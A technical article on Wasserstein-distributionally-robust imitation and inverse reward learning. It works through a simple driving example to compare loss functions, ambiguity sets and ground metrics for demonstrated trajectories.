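# Wasserstein-robust imitation and reward learning from demonstrated trajectories

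## Demonstrations, reward learning and Wasserstein balls

In imitation learning, a system learns how to act from recordings of someone who already acts well, without a programmed objective. The recordings are often few, and a learner that fits them closely also picks up their accidental features. Wasserstein-robust methods guard against this by choosing the policy or reward that does best under the least favourable distribution of demonstrations within a set Wasserstein distance of the recorded ones. This distance measures the work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. Most of the theory comes from inverse optimization, a branch of operations research that infers what people were optimizing from their decisions. It mostly concerns single decisions, whereas a demonstration in driving or robotics is a long sequence of them, so much of the theory has to be adapted carefully.

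### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, and a transition rule: the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy for T steps (T is the horizon) produces a trajectory, or path,

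$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_{T-1},a_{T-1}).$$

Recorded demonstrations seldom come with rewards attached, so the path holds states and actions only.

A linear reward scores each step as $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where the vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists measurable features of the step and $\theta$ lists their weights. Adding up the steps gives the return of the path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau),\qquad \Phi(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

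The vector $\Phi(\tau)$ is the feature total of the path $\tau$. Two different paths with the same feature total have the same return under every linear reward.

A driver on a busy road, whom a learner watches for T = 20 steps, will serve as the example throughout. The state holds the positions and speeds of the driver's car and its neighbours, and the action is a choice of acceleration and steering. Each step has two features. Progress is the distance covered, as a share of the most the car could cover in one step. Closeness is 0 when the nearest car is beyond a safe gap and rises to 1 at contact. Both totals therefore lie between 0 and 20. With weights $\theta=(1,-w)$, the number w is the price the driver puts on closeness, in units of progress, and the learner wants to find it. Suppose that from one starting state, in one pattern of traffic, the road leaves three paths open, and that the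 learner has four demonstrations (the numbers are illustrative):

| Path | Progress total | Closeness total | Return | Times demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 | 1 | 12 − w | 0 |
| Brisk | 15 | 3 | 15 − 3w | 3 |
| Reckless | 18 | 9 | 18 − 9w | 1 |

Much of the literature works with the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for endless tasks, which weights step t by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. With a fixed horizon, a plain average over the T steps can be used instead. Expected return is then T times the average reward under $\rho_\pi$, so the occupancy measure is enough to calculate it. But the occupancy measure loses some of the information in a distribution over whole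 paths. For example, a driver who tailgates for all 20 steps on half of the trips can have the same occupancy measure as one who tailgates for 10 steps on every trip, even though their distributions over paths differ.

### Copying actions or inferring rewards

Behavioral cloning, the direct way to imitate, treats the demonstrated state-action pairs as a supervised learning problem and fits π(a | s) to them. Its known weakness, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, is that a small error takes the learner into states that are rare in the data, where it makes further errors because the policy was fitted to few examples.

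Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the driver's aims, in the form of a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, and then computes a policy for that reward. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Herman and colleagues (2019) argue for learning a reward because it describes behavior more compactly than a policy and can be used to work out good actions in states, or whole environments, that the demonstrations never reached. However, many rewards fit the same behavior.

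If we set the reckless trip aside for now, brisk driving is the only behavior on record. In the table, brisk beats cautious when 15 − 3w exceeds 12 − w, so w must be below 1.5, and it beats reckless when 15 − 3w exceeds 18 − 9w, so w must be above 0.5. Any reward with w between 0.5 and 1.5 explains the data perfectly. So does any positive multiple of such a reward, and so does the same reward with a constant added at every step, since all paths have 20 steps. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because it makes every path optimal.

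Part of this freedom is harmless, because rescaling the reward never changes a choice. Different values of w, however, can lead to different choices. On another stretch of road that offers totals of (14, 2) or (16, 4), a learner with w = 0.6 takes the faster path and a learner with w = 1.4 takes the slower one, though both fitted the first road without error. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* for an agent that minimizes a cost. Any strictly increasing transformation of that cost has the same minimizers, so an observer can at best learn which decisions are optimal in each situation, never the cost itself.

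Two standard methods help select one reward from the many that could explain the demonstrations. The first restricts the class of rewards, commonly to linear combinations of hand-engineered features. The second, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the problem well-posed. Neither method accounts for errors in the demonstrations.

When the reckless trip, in which the driver perhaps misjudged a gap, is added back to the data, w = 0.5 is the only value of w that fits perfectly. At that value, brisk and reckless tie at a return of 13.5, ahead of cautious at 11.5, so all four demonstrations look optimal. A single mistake has moved the estimate from anywhere in a wide interval to its edge, where the learned reward implies that the driver is indifferent between tailgating and not. This is overfitting, and it cannot be detected from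 a good score on the data.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish three ways in which demonstrations can mislead. The true objective may lie outside the class of candidates, for example when a driver also cares about fuel but no candidate includes it. The measurements may be noisy. Or the demonstrator may settle for a decision that is only good enough, because of limited attention or clumsy execution. They regard these imperfections as normal, which seems right when the demonstrators are people.

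### Moving probability mass

The natural summary of N demonstrations is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each recorded path:

$$\hat P_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{\tau_i},$$

where $\delta_{\tau_i}$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on path $\tau_i$. For the driver this means 3/4 on brisk, 1/4 on reckless and nothing on cautious. Ordinary fitting minimizes the average loss under $\hat P_N$, as if the next thousand trips would come in the same proportions.

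To say how far some other distribution Q lies from $\hat P_N$, one first needs a distance $d(\tau,\tau')$ between two single paths, the ground metric. The Wasserstein distance then treats probability as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other, when moving a unit of mass from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ costs $d(\tau,\tau')$:

$$W_1(Q,\hat P_N)=\min_{\Pi}\int d(\tau,\tau')\,d\Pi(\tau,\tau').$$

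Here $\Pi$ ranges over transport plans, that is, joint distributions whose two marginals are Q and $\hat P_N$. A plan records how much mass goes from where to where, and it may split the mass at one path among several destinations. (Raising d to a power p and taking the p-th root at the end gives the distance of order p; order 1 is enough for now.)

The ground distances are 4 between cautious and brisk, 7 between brisk and reckless, and 10 between cautious and reckless. One driver is brisk three quarters of the time and reckless the rest. Q describes another driver, who is cautious a quarter of the time and brisk the rest. Turning the first distribution into Q requires removing a mass of 1/4 from reckless and adding 1/4 to cautious. Moving it directly gives a total mass times distance of 1/4 × 10 = 2.5. Moving 1/4 from reckless to brisk and a different 1/4 from brisk to cautious gives 1/4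 × 7 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.75. If an amount x takes the two-step route and the rest moves directly, the total is 10(1/4 − x) + 11x = 2.5 + x. This is smallest at x = 0, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.5.

With finitely many points, this search is always a linear program, known as the classical transportation problem. In *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis (2020) trace the problem to Monge's 1781 question about hauling material from a mine to building sites.

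### The worst case within a ball

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single distribution $\hat P_N$ with a set of distributions, the ambiguity set, and prepares for the worst of them. With a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ as that set, the learner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell_\theta(\tau)$ is large when the candidate $\theta$ explains the path $\tau$ badly. (When no single Q attains the maximum, a supremum takes its place.) To learn a policy instead of a reward, let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters. It helps to picture a game. The learner commits to $\theta$, and an adversary who knows it then rearranges the demonstrations to make $\theta$ look as bad as possible, on a transport budget of $\varepsilon$.

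The radius $\varepsilon$ limits only the average distance that trips are moved. With $\varepsilon=1$ and the distances above, the adversary can therefore turn a quarter of all trips from brisk into cautious, turn a seventh of them from brisk into reckless, or move every trip by a distance of 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the method reduces to familiar ones at the extremes. A radius of zero leaves only the empirical distribution, which gives ordinary fitting. A radius at least as large as the greatest distance between any two admissible paths lets the adversary put all the probability on the worst path, regardless of the data.

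The Wasserstein distance is one of many that could define the ball, and the obvious rival is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_N)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{\hat P_N(\tau)}.$$

If Q gives any weight to a path that is not in the data, the denominator is zero there and the KL divergence is infinite. If the data contain no cautious trips, no KL ball of finite radius includes a driver who is cautious even once in a million trips. Inside the ball, the adversary can only reweight trips already in the data. Making brisk and reckless trips equally frequent, for instance, gives a divergence of about 0.14. The ball therefore protects against wrong proportions but not against missing behavior. This limitation is severe for trajectories with continuous states, because a new trip almost never repeats an old one exactly, so the true distribution of trips typically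 lies outside every KL ball around the data. Chen and Paschalidis give this as a main reason for preferring the Wasserstein ball, which can contain continuous distributions even though its centre is discrete.

The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_N\,\|\,Q)$, does allow new paths, but moving a share $\delta$ of the probability onto them gives a divergence of $-\log(1 - \delta)$ wherever they lie. A trip that differs from a recorded one by a few centimetres is treated the same as one that ends in the oncoming lane. The Wasserstein ball's whole advantage is that it takes distance into account, so it is only as sensible as the ground metric.

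Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues developed the construction for inverse optimization. In their setting, an agent receives a signal and responds with a decision, and the ball is centered on the empirical distribution of signal-response pairs. In driving, the signal would be the starting state and the traffic, and the response would be the path. The analogy is close when the driver's actions determine the path, but looser when transitions are partly random, because a path may then have a poor return through bad luck rather than a bad decision.

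### The same distance as a training loss

Most work on imitation learning with Wasserstein distances has the learner minimize the distance between its behavior and the expert's, rather than using the distance for robustness. Earlier adversarial methods trained a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and rewarded the learner for fooling it. This amounts to minimizing a divergence that compares probabilities point by point, and the training signal fades when the learner and expert visit different states, as they do early in training. Even then, the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are.

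Xiao and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes

$$-H(\pi)+W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. By duality, the distance here equals the largest gap in average reward between expert and learner, over all rewards that change no faster than the ground metric allows. The function that attains the gap can therefore serve as the reward for training. There is an opponent in this scheme too, hence "adversarial" in the title, but it picks the reward and leaves the demonstrations alone. In their robotic experiments the method beat its baselines and needed only one expert demonstration.

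*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) keeps the scheme but changes the ground metric. Straight-line distance between states can mislead, because a point just behind a wall is near the goal but may have no way of reaching it. The method first trains a network on a small set of random movements, so that its internal representation reflects which states lead to which, and then measures distance in that representation. It reached expert-level results on simulated locomotion tasks from a single demonstration without recorded actions. Straight-line distance can also mislead in a Wasserstein ball, since a poor metric can put the wrong paths a short distance away, within the adversary's reach. A further variant, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), matches the distribution of returns, which also brings the learner close to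 the expert in the variance of the return and in its worst outcomes.

In all these methods the recorded behavior is the target, so a learner that reduced its distance from the four trips to zero would drive recklessly one time in four. Robust methods use the distance in the constraint on the adversary instead of in the objective, and a larger allowed distance means less trust in the recordings.

### Doubt about demonstrations and doubt about dynamics

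The vocabulary is confusing in a second way. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) also takes a worst case over a set of distributions, but its set contains transition rules. It allows for the road being wet when the learner drives, for example, but keeps the driver's recorded choices as the standard. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), the adversary also selects the transition model. The use of a Wasserstein ball doesn't identify the kind of uncertainty either, since *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) puts such balls around the transition probabilities.

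Uncertainty about the demonstration can be hard to distinguish from uncertainty about the system. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) puts a Wasserstein ball around each state on the expert's path, but bases the radius on how far disturbances and modelling errors could push the real system off its nominal course.

Uncertainty about demonstrations is different because it concerns whether the same driver, on the same dry road, would have produced other paths on another day. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues model this uncertainty, as does *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020), which places a ball around the noisy decisions of someone who trades off several goals. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) also models it, estimating the utility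 functions of several agents against the worst dataset within a Wasserstein radius of the noisy one.

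## The worst-case objective and the choice of loss

The worst-case problem leaves two choices open: how to score a single path, and how to combine the scores of many paths. With a general rule $\rho$ for combining them, the learner solves

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \rho^{Q}\big(\ell_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of candidate rewards, and the risk $\rho^Q$ summarizes the losses as a single number when trajectories follow the distribution $Q$. The simplest risk is the mean loss.

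Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues state this objective for signal-response pairs. For a driver whose actions fully determine the path, the signal is the starting state, the agent's possible decisions are the set $\mathcal T(s_0)$ of paths that the car and the road allow from that state, and the agent's cost is the negative of the return. Since a path includes its starting state, each path corresponds to one signal-response pair. The set $\mathcal T(s_0)$ is much larger than the set of options in most single decisions. With 25 possible actions at each of 20 steps, it holds about $10^{28}$ paths.

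### Losses built on the return

The suboptimality loss is the return that a path gives up compared with the best path from the same start:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{sub}}_\theta(\tau)=\max_{\tau'\in\mathcal T(s_0)}\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau')-\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau).$$

When the penalty weight on closeness is w = 1, the cautious, brisk and reckless paths have returns of 11, 12 and 9, so their losses are 1, 0 and 3. The loss is convex in $\theta$ because it is a maximum of linear functions minus a linear function. Evaluating it requires only a planner that finds the best path for a given reward. The zero reward is still a trivial minimum, and Li, Wu and Mao (2025) count this among the loss's weaknesses in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues exclude the zero reward by normalizing the weights, for instance by requiring the largest absolute weight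 to equal 1. In the driver example, fixing the weight on progress at 1 also excludes it.

A learner that wants to predict where the car will go may prefer the predictability loss, the squared distance from the recorded path to the nearest path that is optimal under $\theta$:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{pred}}_\theta(\tau)=\min_{\tau'\in\mathcal T^\star_\theta(s_0)}\|\tau-\tau'\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal T^\star_\theta(s_0)$ is the set of optimal paths. The trouble is that $\theta$ affects this loss only through the optimal set, so the learner has to solve one optimization problem inside another. As w changes, the optimal path stays the same for a while and then switches. With the ground distances from the earlier example, the average loss over the four trips is 12.25 for every w strictly between 0.5 and 1.5, 36.75 for w between 0 and 0.5, and 0 at exactly 0.5. The function is flat on both sides of its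 minimum, so no slope leads a search there.

Minimizing the predictability loss is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Kitaoka (2026) notes in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* that this holds even when the agent's own problem is convex. Li and colleagues describe the usual fallback, which is to try every $\theta$ on a grid. That works for one unknown price, but ten weights with 100 values each make $10^{20}$ combinations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* uses such a loss despite the difficulty, to improve prediction. Its loss is the squared distance to the set of efficient decisions, which it approximates with a sample of possible trade-offs, and the resulting robust problem is non-convex.

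The first-order loss replaces the reward with its tangent at the recorded path. For a reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ that is differentiable in the path, it is

$$\ell^{\mathrm{first}}_\theta(\tau)=\max_{\tau'\in\mathcal T(s_0)}\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\cdot(\tau'-\tau).$$

If the reward is linear in the path, it equals its tangent approximation, so the two losses are equal. They are also equal for the driver if the feature total replaces the path.

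Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove an ordering of the three losses. In terms of rewards, it requires R to be concave and differentiable, and the proof also relies on a convex set of admissible paths. Let $\gamma\ge 0$ be the largest number for which

$$R_\theta(\tau')\le R_\theta(\tau)+\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\cdot(\tau'-\tau)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\tau'-\tau\|^2$$

holds for all pairs of admissible paths with the same start. Then

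$$\ell^{\mathrm{first}}_\theta(\tau)\ \ge\ \ell^{\mathrm{sub}}_\theta(\tau)\ \ge\ \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\ell^{\mathrm{pred}}_\theta(\tau).$$

The left inequality follows from dropping the quadratic term and maximizing over $\tau'$, because the tangent gives an upper bound on how much the agent could gain by changing path. The right inequality follows from expanding around an optimal path $\tau^\star$. No admissible direction from $\tau^\star$ increases the objective, so the gradient term is at most zero, and the objective at any other path $\tau$ is lower by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\tau-\tau^\star\|^2$.

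With linear rewards, $\gamma$ is zero and the right-hand inequality is trivial. At w = 0.51, the reckless trip is suboptimal by only 0.06, but its squared distance from the brisk trip, the only optimal path, is 49. A quadratic penalty on states and actions would make $\gamma$ positive, but Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that for quadratic candidates, evaluating the worst case of the suboptimality loss at a fixed $\theta$ is NP-hard, even with a single observation, because the adversary has to maximize a convex function. They use a computable upper bound instead. For linear candidates, the worst case reduces to a finite conic program under convexity conditions. A linear reward therefore makes the robust problem solvable but doesn't ensure that the predicted path will resemble the driver's. This is acceptable if the goal is high return, but a real drawback if the goal is to forecast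 positions.

The ordering also favors the suboptimality loss over the first-order loss, because the suboptimality loss bounds prediction error more tightly. The first-order loss has the advantage of remaining tractable when several agents respond to one another strategically, as drivers do when they merge.

The bounded-rationality loss forgives a shortfall of up to $\delta$:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{br}}_\theta(\tau)=\max\{\ell^{\mathrm{sub}}_\theta(\tau)-\delta,\,0\}.$$

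This loss suits an observer who knows roughly how careless the agent is. If $\delta$ is unknown and the data have no other defect, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating $\delta$ as the smallest value for which some candidate explains every response. For the four trips, the estimate is $\delta=0$ because w = 0.5 explains them all, so it treats the driver as faultless.

### Losses built on probabilities

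Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the driver as random. Under deterministic dynamics it gives each path a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau))$, and its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded path:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{ent}}_\theta(\tau)=\log\!\!\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal T(s_0)}\!\!\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau')\big)-\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau).$$

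The maximum-entropy log loss is the suboptimality loss with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. With K available paths, the soft maximum exceeds the hard one by at most log K, so the log loss lies between $\ell^{\mathrm{sub}}$ and $\ell^{\mathrm{sub}}+\log K$. More generally, Li and colleagues add a strongly convex penalty to the agent's problem and show that the suboptimality loss of the penalized problem is a Fenchel–Young loss, a type used to predict structured objects such as rankings. If the agent chooses a distribution over paths and the penalty is negative entropy, this gives the maximum-entropy loss. It is unknown whether minimizing the plain suboptimality loss controls the distance between predicted and true decisions, but Li and colleagues prove that minimizing their penalized version does. Their result covers ordinary fitting, without an adversary.

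The table gives the losses at w = 1 and, in the last column, the w that minimizes the average over the four trips.

| Loss | Cautious | Brisk | Reckless | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality, first-order | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Predictability | 16 | 0 | 49 | 0.5 |
| Bounded rationality, δ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | any from 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Maximum-entropy log loss | 1.35 | 0.35 | 3.35 | about 0.63 |

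Behavioral cloning uses a log loss too, but on actions:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{bc}}_\pi(\tau)=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The negative log-likelihood needs no reward, planner or model of the dynamics, but its worst case over a Wasserstein ball can be infinite. This happens for any positive radius if the policy gives zero probability to an action that the adversary can put into a trajectory. A Gaussian policy avoids zeros, but its loss grows with the square of the deviation in the action, while the transport cost typically grows only in proportion to the deviation. The adversary can therefore move a mass of $\varepsilon/D$ over a distance $D$ and raise the average loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon D$, which grows without bound as $D$ increases. Bounding the actions keeps the Gaussian loss finite, as does using a ball of order 2, where the transport cost also grows with the square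 of the deviation.

A small cloning loss on the recorded states also does not ensure good driving. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) gives a three-state example, with one state missing from the data, where lowering the average loss need not narrow the gap in return between learner and expert. The paper's remedy is to minimize the worst-case loss over a set of state distributions, which helps if the set contains the expert's true state distribution.

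### From the mean to the tail

A learner that minimizes the mean loss may explain quiet roads well and junctions badly. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ replaces the mean with the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha(\ell_\theta)=\inf_{t}\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_{Q}\big[\max(\ell_\theta(\tau)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At w = 1 the four trips have suboptimality losses of 0, 0, 0 and 3. Their CVaR is 0.75 at $\alpha=1$, where it equals the mean, then 1.5 at $\alpha=1/2$ and 3 at $\alpha=1/4$. CVaR approaches the largest loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

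CVaR can also be read as a second adversary that may multiply the probability of any path by up to $1/\alpha$. When CVaR is combined with the Wasserstein ball, the adversary first moves trips and then overweights the worst of them. This is useful for guarding against rare but real situations, but not against a bad recording, since it makes the reckless trip count for more. The plain value-at-risk, a quantile of the losses, does the opposite. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that at level $\alpha$ it is zero as soon as a candidate explains a share $1-\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha=1/4$, the three brisk trips suffice, and every $w$ from 0.5 to 1.5 fits perfectly again. The drawback is that the learner also ignores a quarter of the trips when they are genuine.

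### What the learner should predict

How to treat the reckless trip depends on why it is in the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish three imperfections, and each suggests a different target.

Under measurement noise, the driver took the brisk path but a faulty sensor recorded something else, so the learner should predict the path without the error. The noise is consistent if every noisy observation is still a feasible decision, and inconsistent otherwise. Noise in trajectories is almost always inconsistent, because consecutive positions have to agree with the speed and acceleration between them, and independent errors of a few centimetres in each position break that agreement. A recorded path can then have a negative suboptimality loss, because it appears to do better than any path the car could take. If the adversary may use only feasible paths, a ball with a radius smaller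 than the average distance from the recordings to their nearest feasible paths is empty.

Under bounded rationality, the driver actually tailgated after misjudging a gap. An observer who wants to predict this driver should expect such trips to recur, and so should not filter them out. A sensor error and a misjudged gap can leave the same recording, so the data alone may not distinguish them.

The remaining possibility is that the true reward lies outside the candidate class. Perhaps the driver was saving fuel in another car's slipstream, so the trip was optimal for a reward that no w can express. The learner should still try to predict the trip, although even the best candidate will do so only roughly. To do better, the learner needs a fuel feature. A larger ball is a poor remedy because it changes the distribution of paths but not the class of rewards.

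Prediction is also not always the goal, since a robot that learns from a careless driver should usually drive better than the driver did. Kitaoka observes that when demonstrations are suboptimal, the suboptimality loss is positive even at the true weights, and minimizing it produces compromise weights. If the driver's true weight is 1, the average loss there is 0.75, and minimizing the loss gives a weight of 0.5 instead. His alternative loss compares the best path overall with the best path that is at least as good as the demonstration on every feature. In five experiments, it improved the prediction of decisions that outperform the demonstration in 14 of 15 pairings of experiment and optimization method. For the reckless trip, the new loss equals the old one, because neither alternative path makes as much progress and so neither can replace the demonstration.

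### What the adversary may alter

The adversary can change everything in a path, including the starting state. The only limits are the budget $\varepsilon$ and the support set, the collection of paths to which Q may give weight. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues take the support to be all pairs of a possible signal and a decision feasible for it. The counterpart for a deterministic system with transition rule f is

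$$\Xi=\{\tau:\ s_0\in\mathcal S_0,\ a_t\in\mathcal A,\ s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)\ \text{for every recorded transition}\},$$

where $\mathcal S_0$ and $\mathcal A$ are the possible starting states and actions.

Suppose first that the support holds only the driver's three real paths, and take the mean of the suboptimality loss. For w between 0.5 and 1.5 and a small radius, the worst case is

$$\frac{6w-3}{4}+\varepsilon\,\max\Big\{\frac{3-2w}{4},\ \frac{6w-3}{7}\Big\}.$$

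The first term is the average loss on the four trips. The second is the budget times the largest increase in loss per unit of distance that the adversary can get by turning brisk trips into cautious or reckless ones. At $\varepsilon=1$ the sum is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and the estimate of w stays at 0.5 for every radius below 3. This is less protection than the word "robust" suggests. The worst case guards against behavior that is missing from the data, but a bad demonstration in the data keeps its influence because an adversary trying to raise the loss has no reason to remove a trip that already raises it.

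Now suppose the adversary can use an impossible path, in which the driver takes the same actions as on the brisk trip, but the car slips backward between steps and never comes near another vehicle. Its totals are 12 for progress and 0 for closeness. Suppose also that the ground metric puts it only 1.5 from the brisk trip because the actions match. The suboptimality loss still compares each path with only the three real ones. Turning brisk trips into the impossible path adds $(3-3w)/1.5=2-2w$ to the loss per unit of distance, which at w = 0.5 is twice the gain from cautious trips. At $\varepsilon=1$, the minimum worst-case loss rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and now occurs at w ≈ 0.83.

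The learner now penalizes closeness more heavily because of a trip that nobody could drive. If the driver's true penalty is 0.6, then on a road that offers totals of (14, 2) or (17, 6), the learner takes the slower path, (14, 2), where the driver would take the faster one. The value 0.83 did not come from evidence about the driver, although it may seem more plausible than 0.5 because it lies well inside the range that the brisk trips alone allow.

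Forbidding paths that violate the dynamics is worthwhile but easy only for some systems. Linear dynamics $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$ add linear equations to the description of the support and keep it convex if the sets of starting states and actions are convex. A steered car moves along curves, so its set of possible paths is generally not convex, and the published reformulation for linear rewards no longer applies directly. The learner must then approximate the dynamics or accept some impossible paths.

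Random transitions raise a further difficulty, because a distribution can consist entirely of possible paths and still come from no policy. Imagine that the car in front brakes hard on one trip in a hundred. The adversary may choose a Q in which it brakes on every trip, although no way of driving could bring that about, and the loss then blames the driver for bad luck. To exclude this, Q would have to satisfy

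$$Q(h_t,s_{t+1})=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,Q(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the path up to and including $a_t$, and P is the true transition rule. The condition is linear in Q, so the ambiguity set would remain convex, but the formulation of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues doesn't include it. A small ball might also contain no distribution that meets it, since a handful of trips rarely reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. With deterministic dynamics the difficulty disappears, because some policy, possibly one with memory, generates any distribution over the feasible paths from a given start.

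### The nearest published versions

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to pose this objective for whole state-action paths under given dynamics. The closest in form is Snow and Krishnamurthy's *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025). They observe how a group of agents, such as drones under radar surveillance, responds to a series of probes. Their order-1 Wasserstein ball is centered on a single point, the whole series of noisy responses. Their loss is the smallest slack with which the responses satisfy the inequalities that efficient coordination implies. However, each response solves its own budget-constrained problem and no transition rule links it to the next, so impossible paths don't arise.

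Aboudonia and Hovakimyan learn a policy from expert trajectories, but with a separate Wasserstein ball of order 2 for each state. The loss is the gap between the learner's and the expert's actions, and between the derivatives of their policies, under the worst distribution in each ball. Because the adversary chooses each time step's distribution separately, the shifted states need not form a path. The expert's actions away from the recorded path are unknown, so the method extrapolates them with a Taylor expansion, which becomes less reliable as the radius grows. Its forerunner, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), trained the policy on the ordinary average loss and relied on an adaptive controller for robustness.

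*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) starts from N recorded trajectories of length T but puts the ball around the distribution of the disturbances that acted on the system. If the dynamics then generate each path from its disturbances, every worst-case path is possible under those dynamics. The method designs a controller and does not infer a demonstrator's aims, but reward learning could also put the ball around disturbances to keep the adversary from choosing impossible trajectories, such as those in which cars slip backward.

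## Measuring the distance between state-action paths

The car that slipped backward moved the estimate of w from 0.5 to 0.83 only because the ground metric put its path 1.5 from the brisk trip. If the metric is instead the Euclidean distance between feature totals, (12, 0) and (15, 3), the two paths are 4.2 apart. The adversary then gains more per unit of distance by turning brisk trips into cautious ones, and the estimate stays at 0.5. The demonstrations, the loss and the radius are the same in both cases. The ground metric determines which errors the adversary can introduce within the radius, and neither the data nor the theory specifies which metric to use.

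### Adding up the steps

The usual starting point is a step distance $\delta_t$ between $(s_t,a_t)$ and $(s'_t,a'_t)$. There are three common ways to combine the T step distances into one number:

$$d_{\mathrm{sum}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t,\qquad d_2=\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad d_{\max}=\max_t\,\delta_t.$$

If the step distance is a metric, so are all three path distances. This means they are symmetric, are zero only for identical paths, and obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two paths is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

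Suppose the per-step reward has Lipschitz constant L, so it changes by at most L for each unit of step distance. The returns R of two paths then satisfy

$$|R(\tau)-R(\tau')|\ \le\ L\,d_{\mathrm{sum}}\ \le\ \sqrt T\,L\,d_2\ \le\ T\,L\,d_{\max}.$$

The second inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last two are equalities when every step deviates by the same amount. The return therefore has Lipschitz constant $L$, $\sqrt T\,L$ or $T\,L$, depending on the metric. For linear rewards, the constant is a dual norm of the weights. In a ball of order 1, the adversary can lower the expected return by at most this constant times $\varepsilon$, and it reaches that limit if it can reduce the reward at the full rate in every step. The suboptimality loss rises by the same amount if the adversary does not change the starting state; otherwise, the best attainable return changes too.

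If two paths differ by 0.1 at only one step, the distance between them is 0.1 under all three metrics. With the radius set to 0.1, T = 20 and L = 1, the penalty is 0.1 for the sum, 0.45 for the Euclidean distance and 2.0 for the maximum.

The maximum gives a penalty twenty times as large as the sum does because the radius was set from an error at a single step. If the designer instead wants to cover an error of 0.1 at every step, the radius becomes 2.0 for the sum, 0.45 for the Euclidean distance and 0.1 for the maximum, and all three penalties equal 2.0. A radius can therefore be interpreted only together with its metric, and a radius tuned on short trips does not carry over to long ones. Under the maximum, for example, going from 20 steps to 80 at the same radius quadruples the penalty.

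Once the radius fits the intended error, the metrics still differ in what else they let through.

| Deviation | Sum | Euclidean | Maximum | Largest change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in one step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 in every step | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 in one step | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

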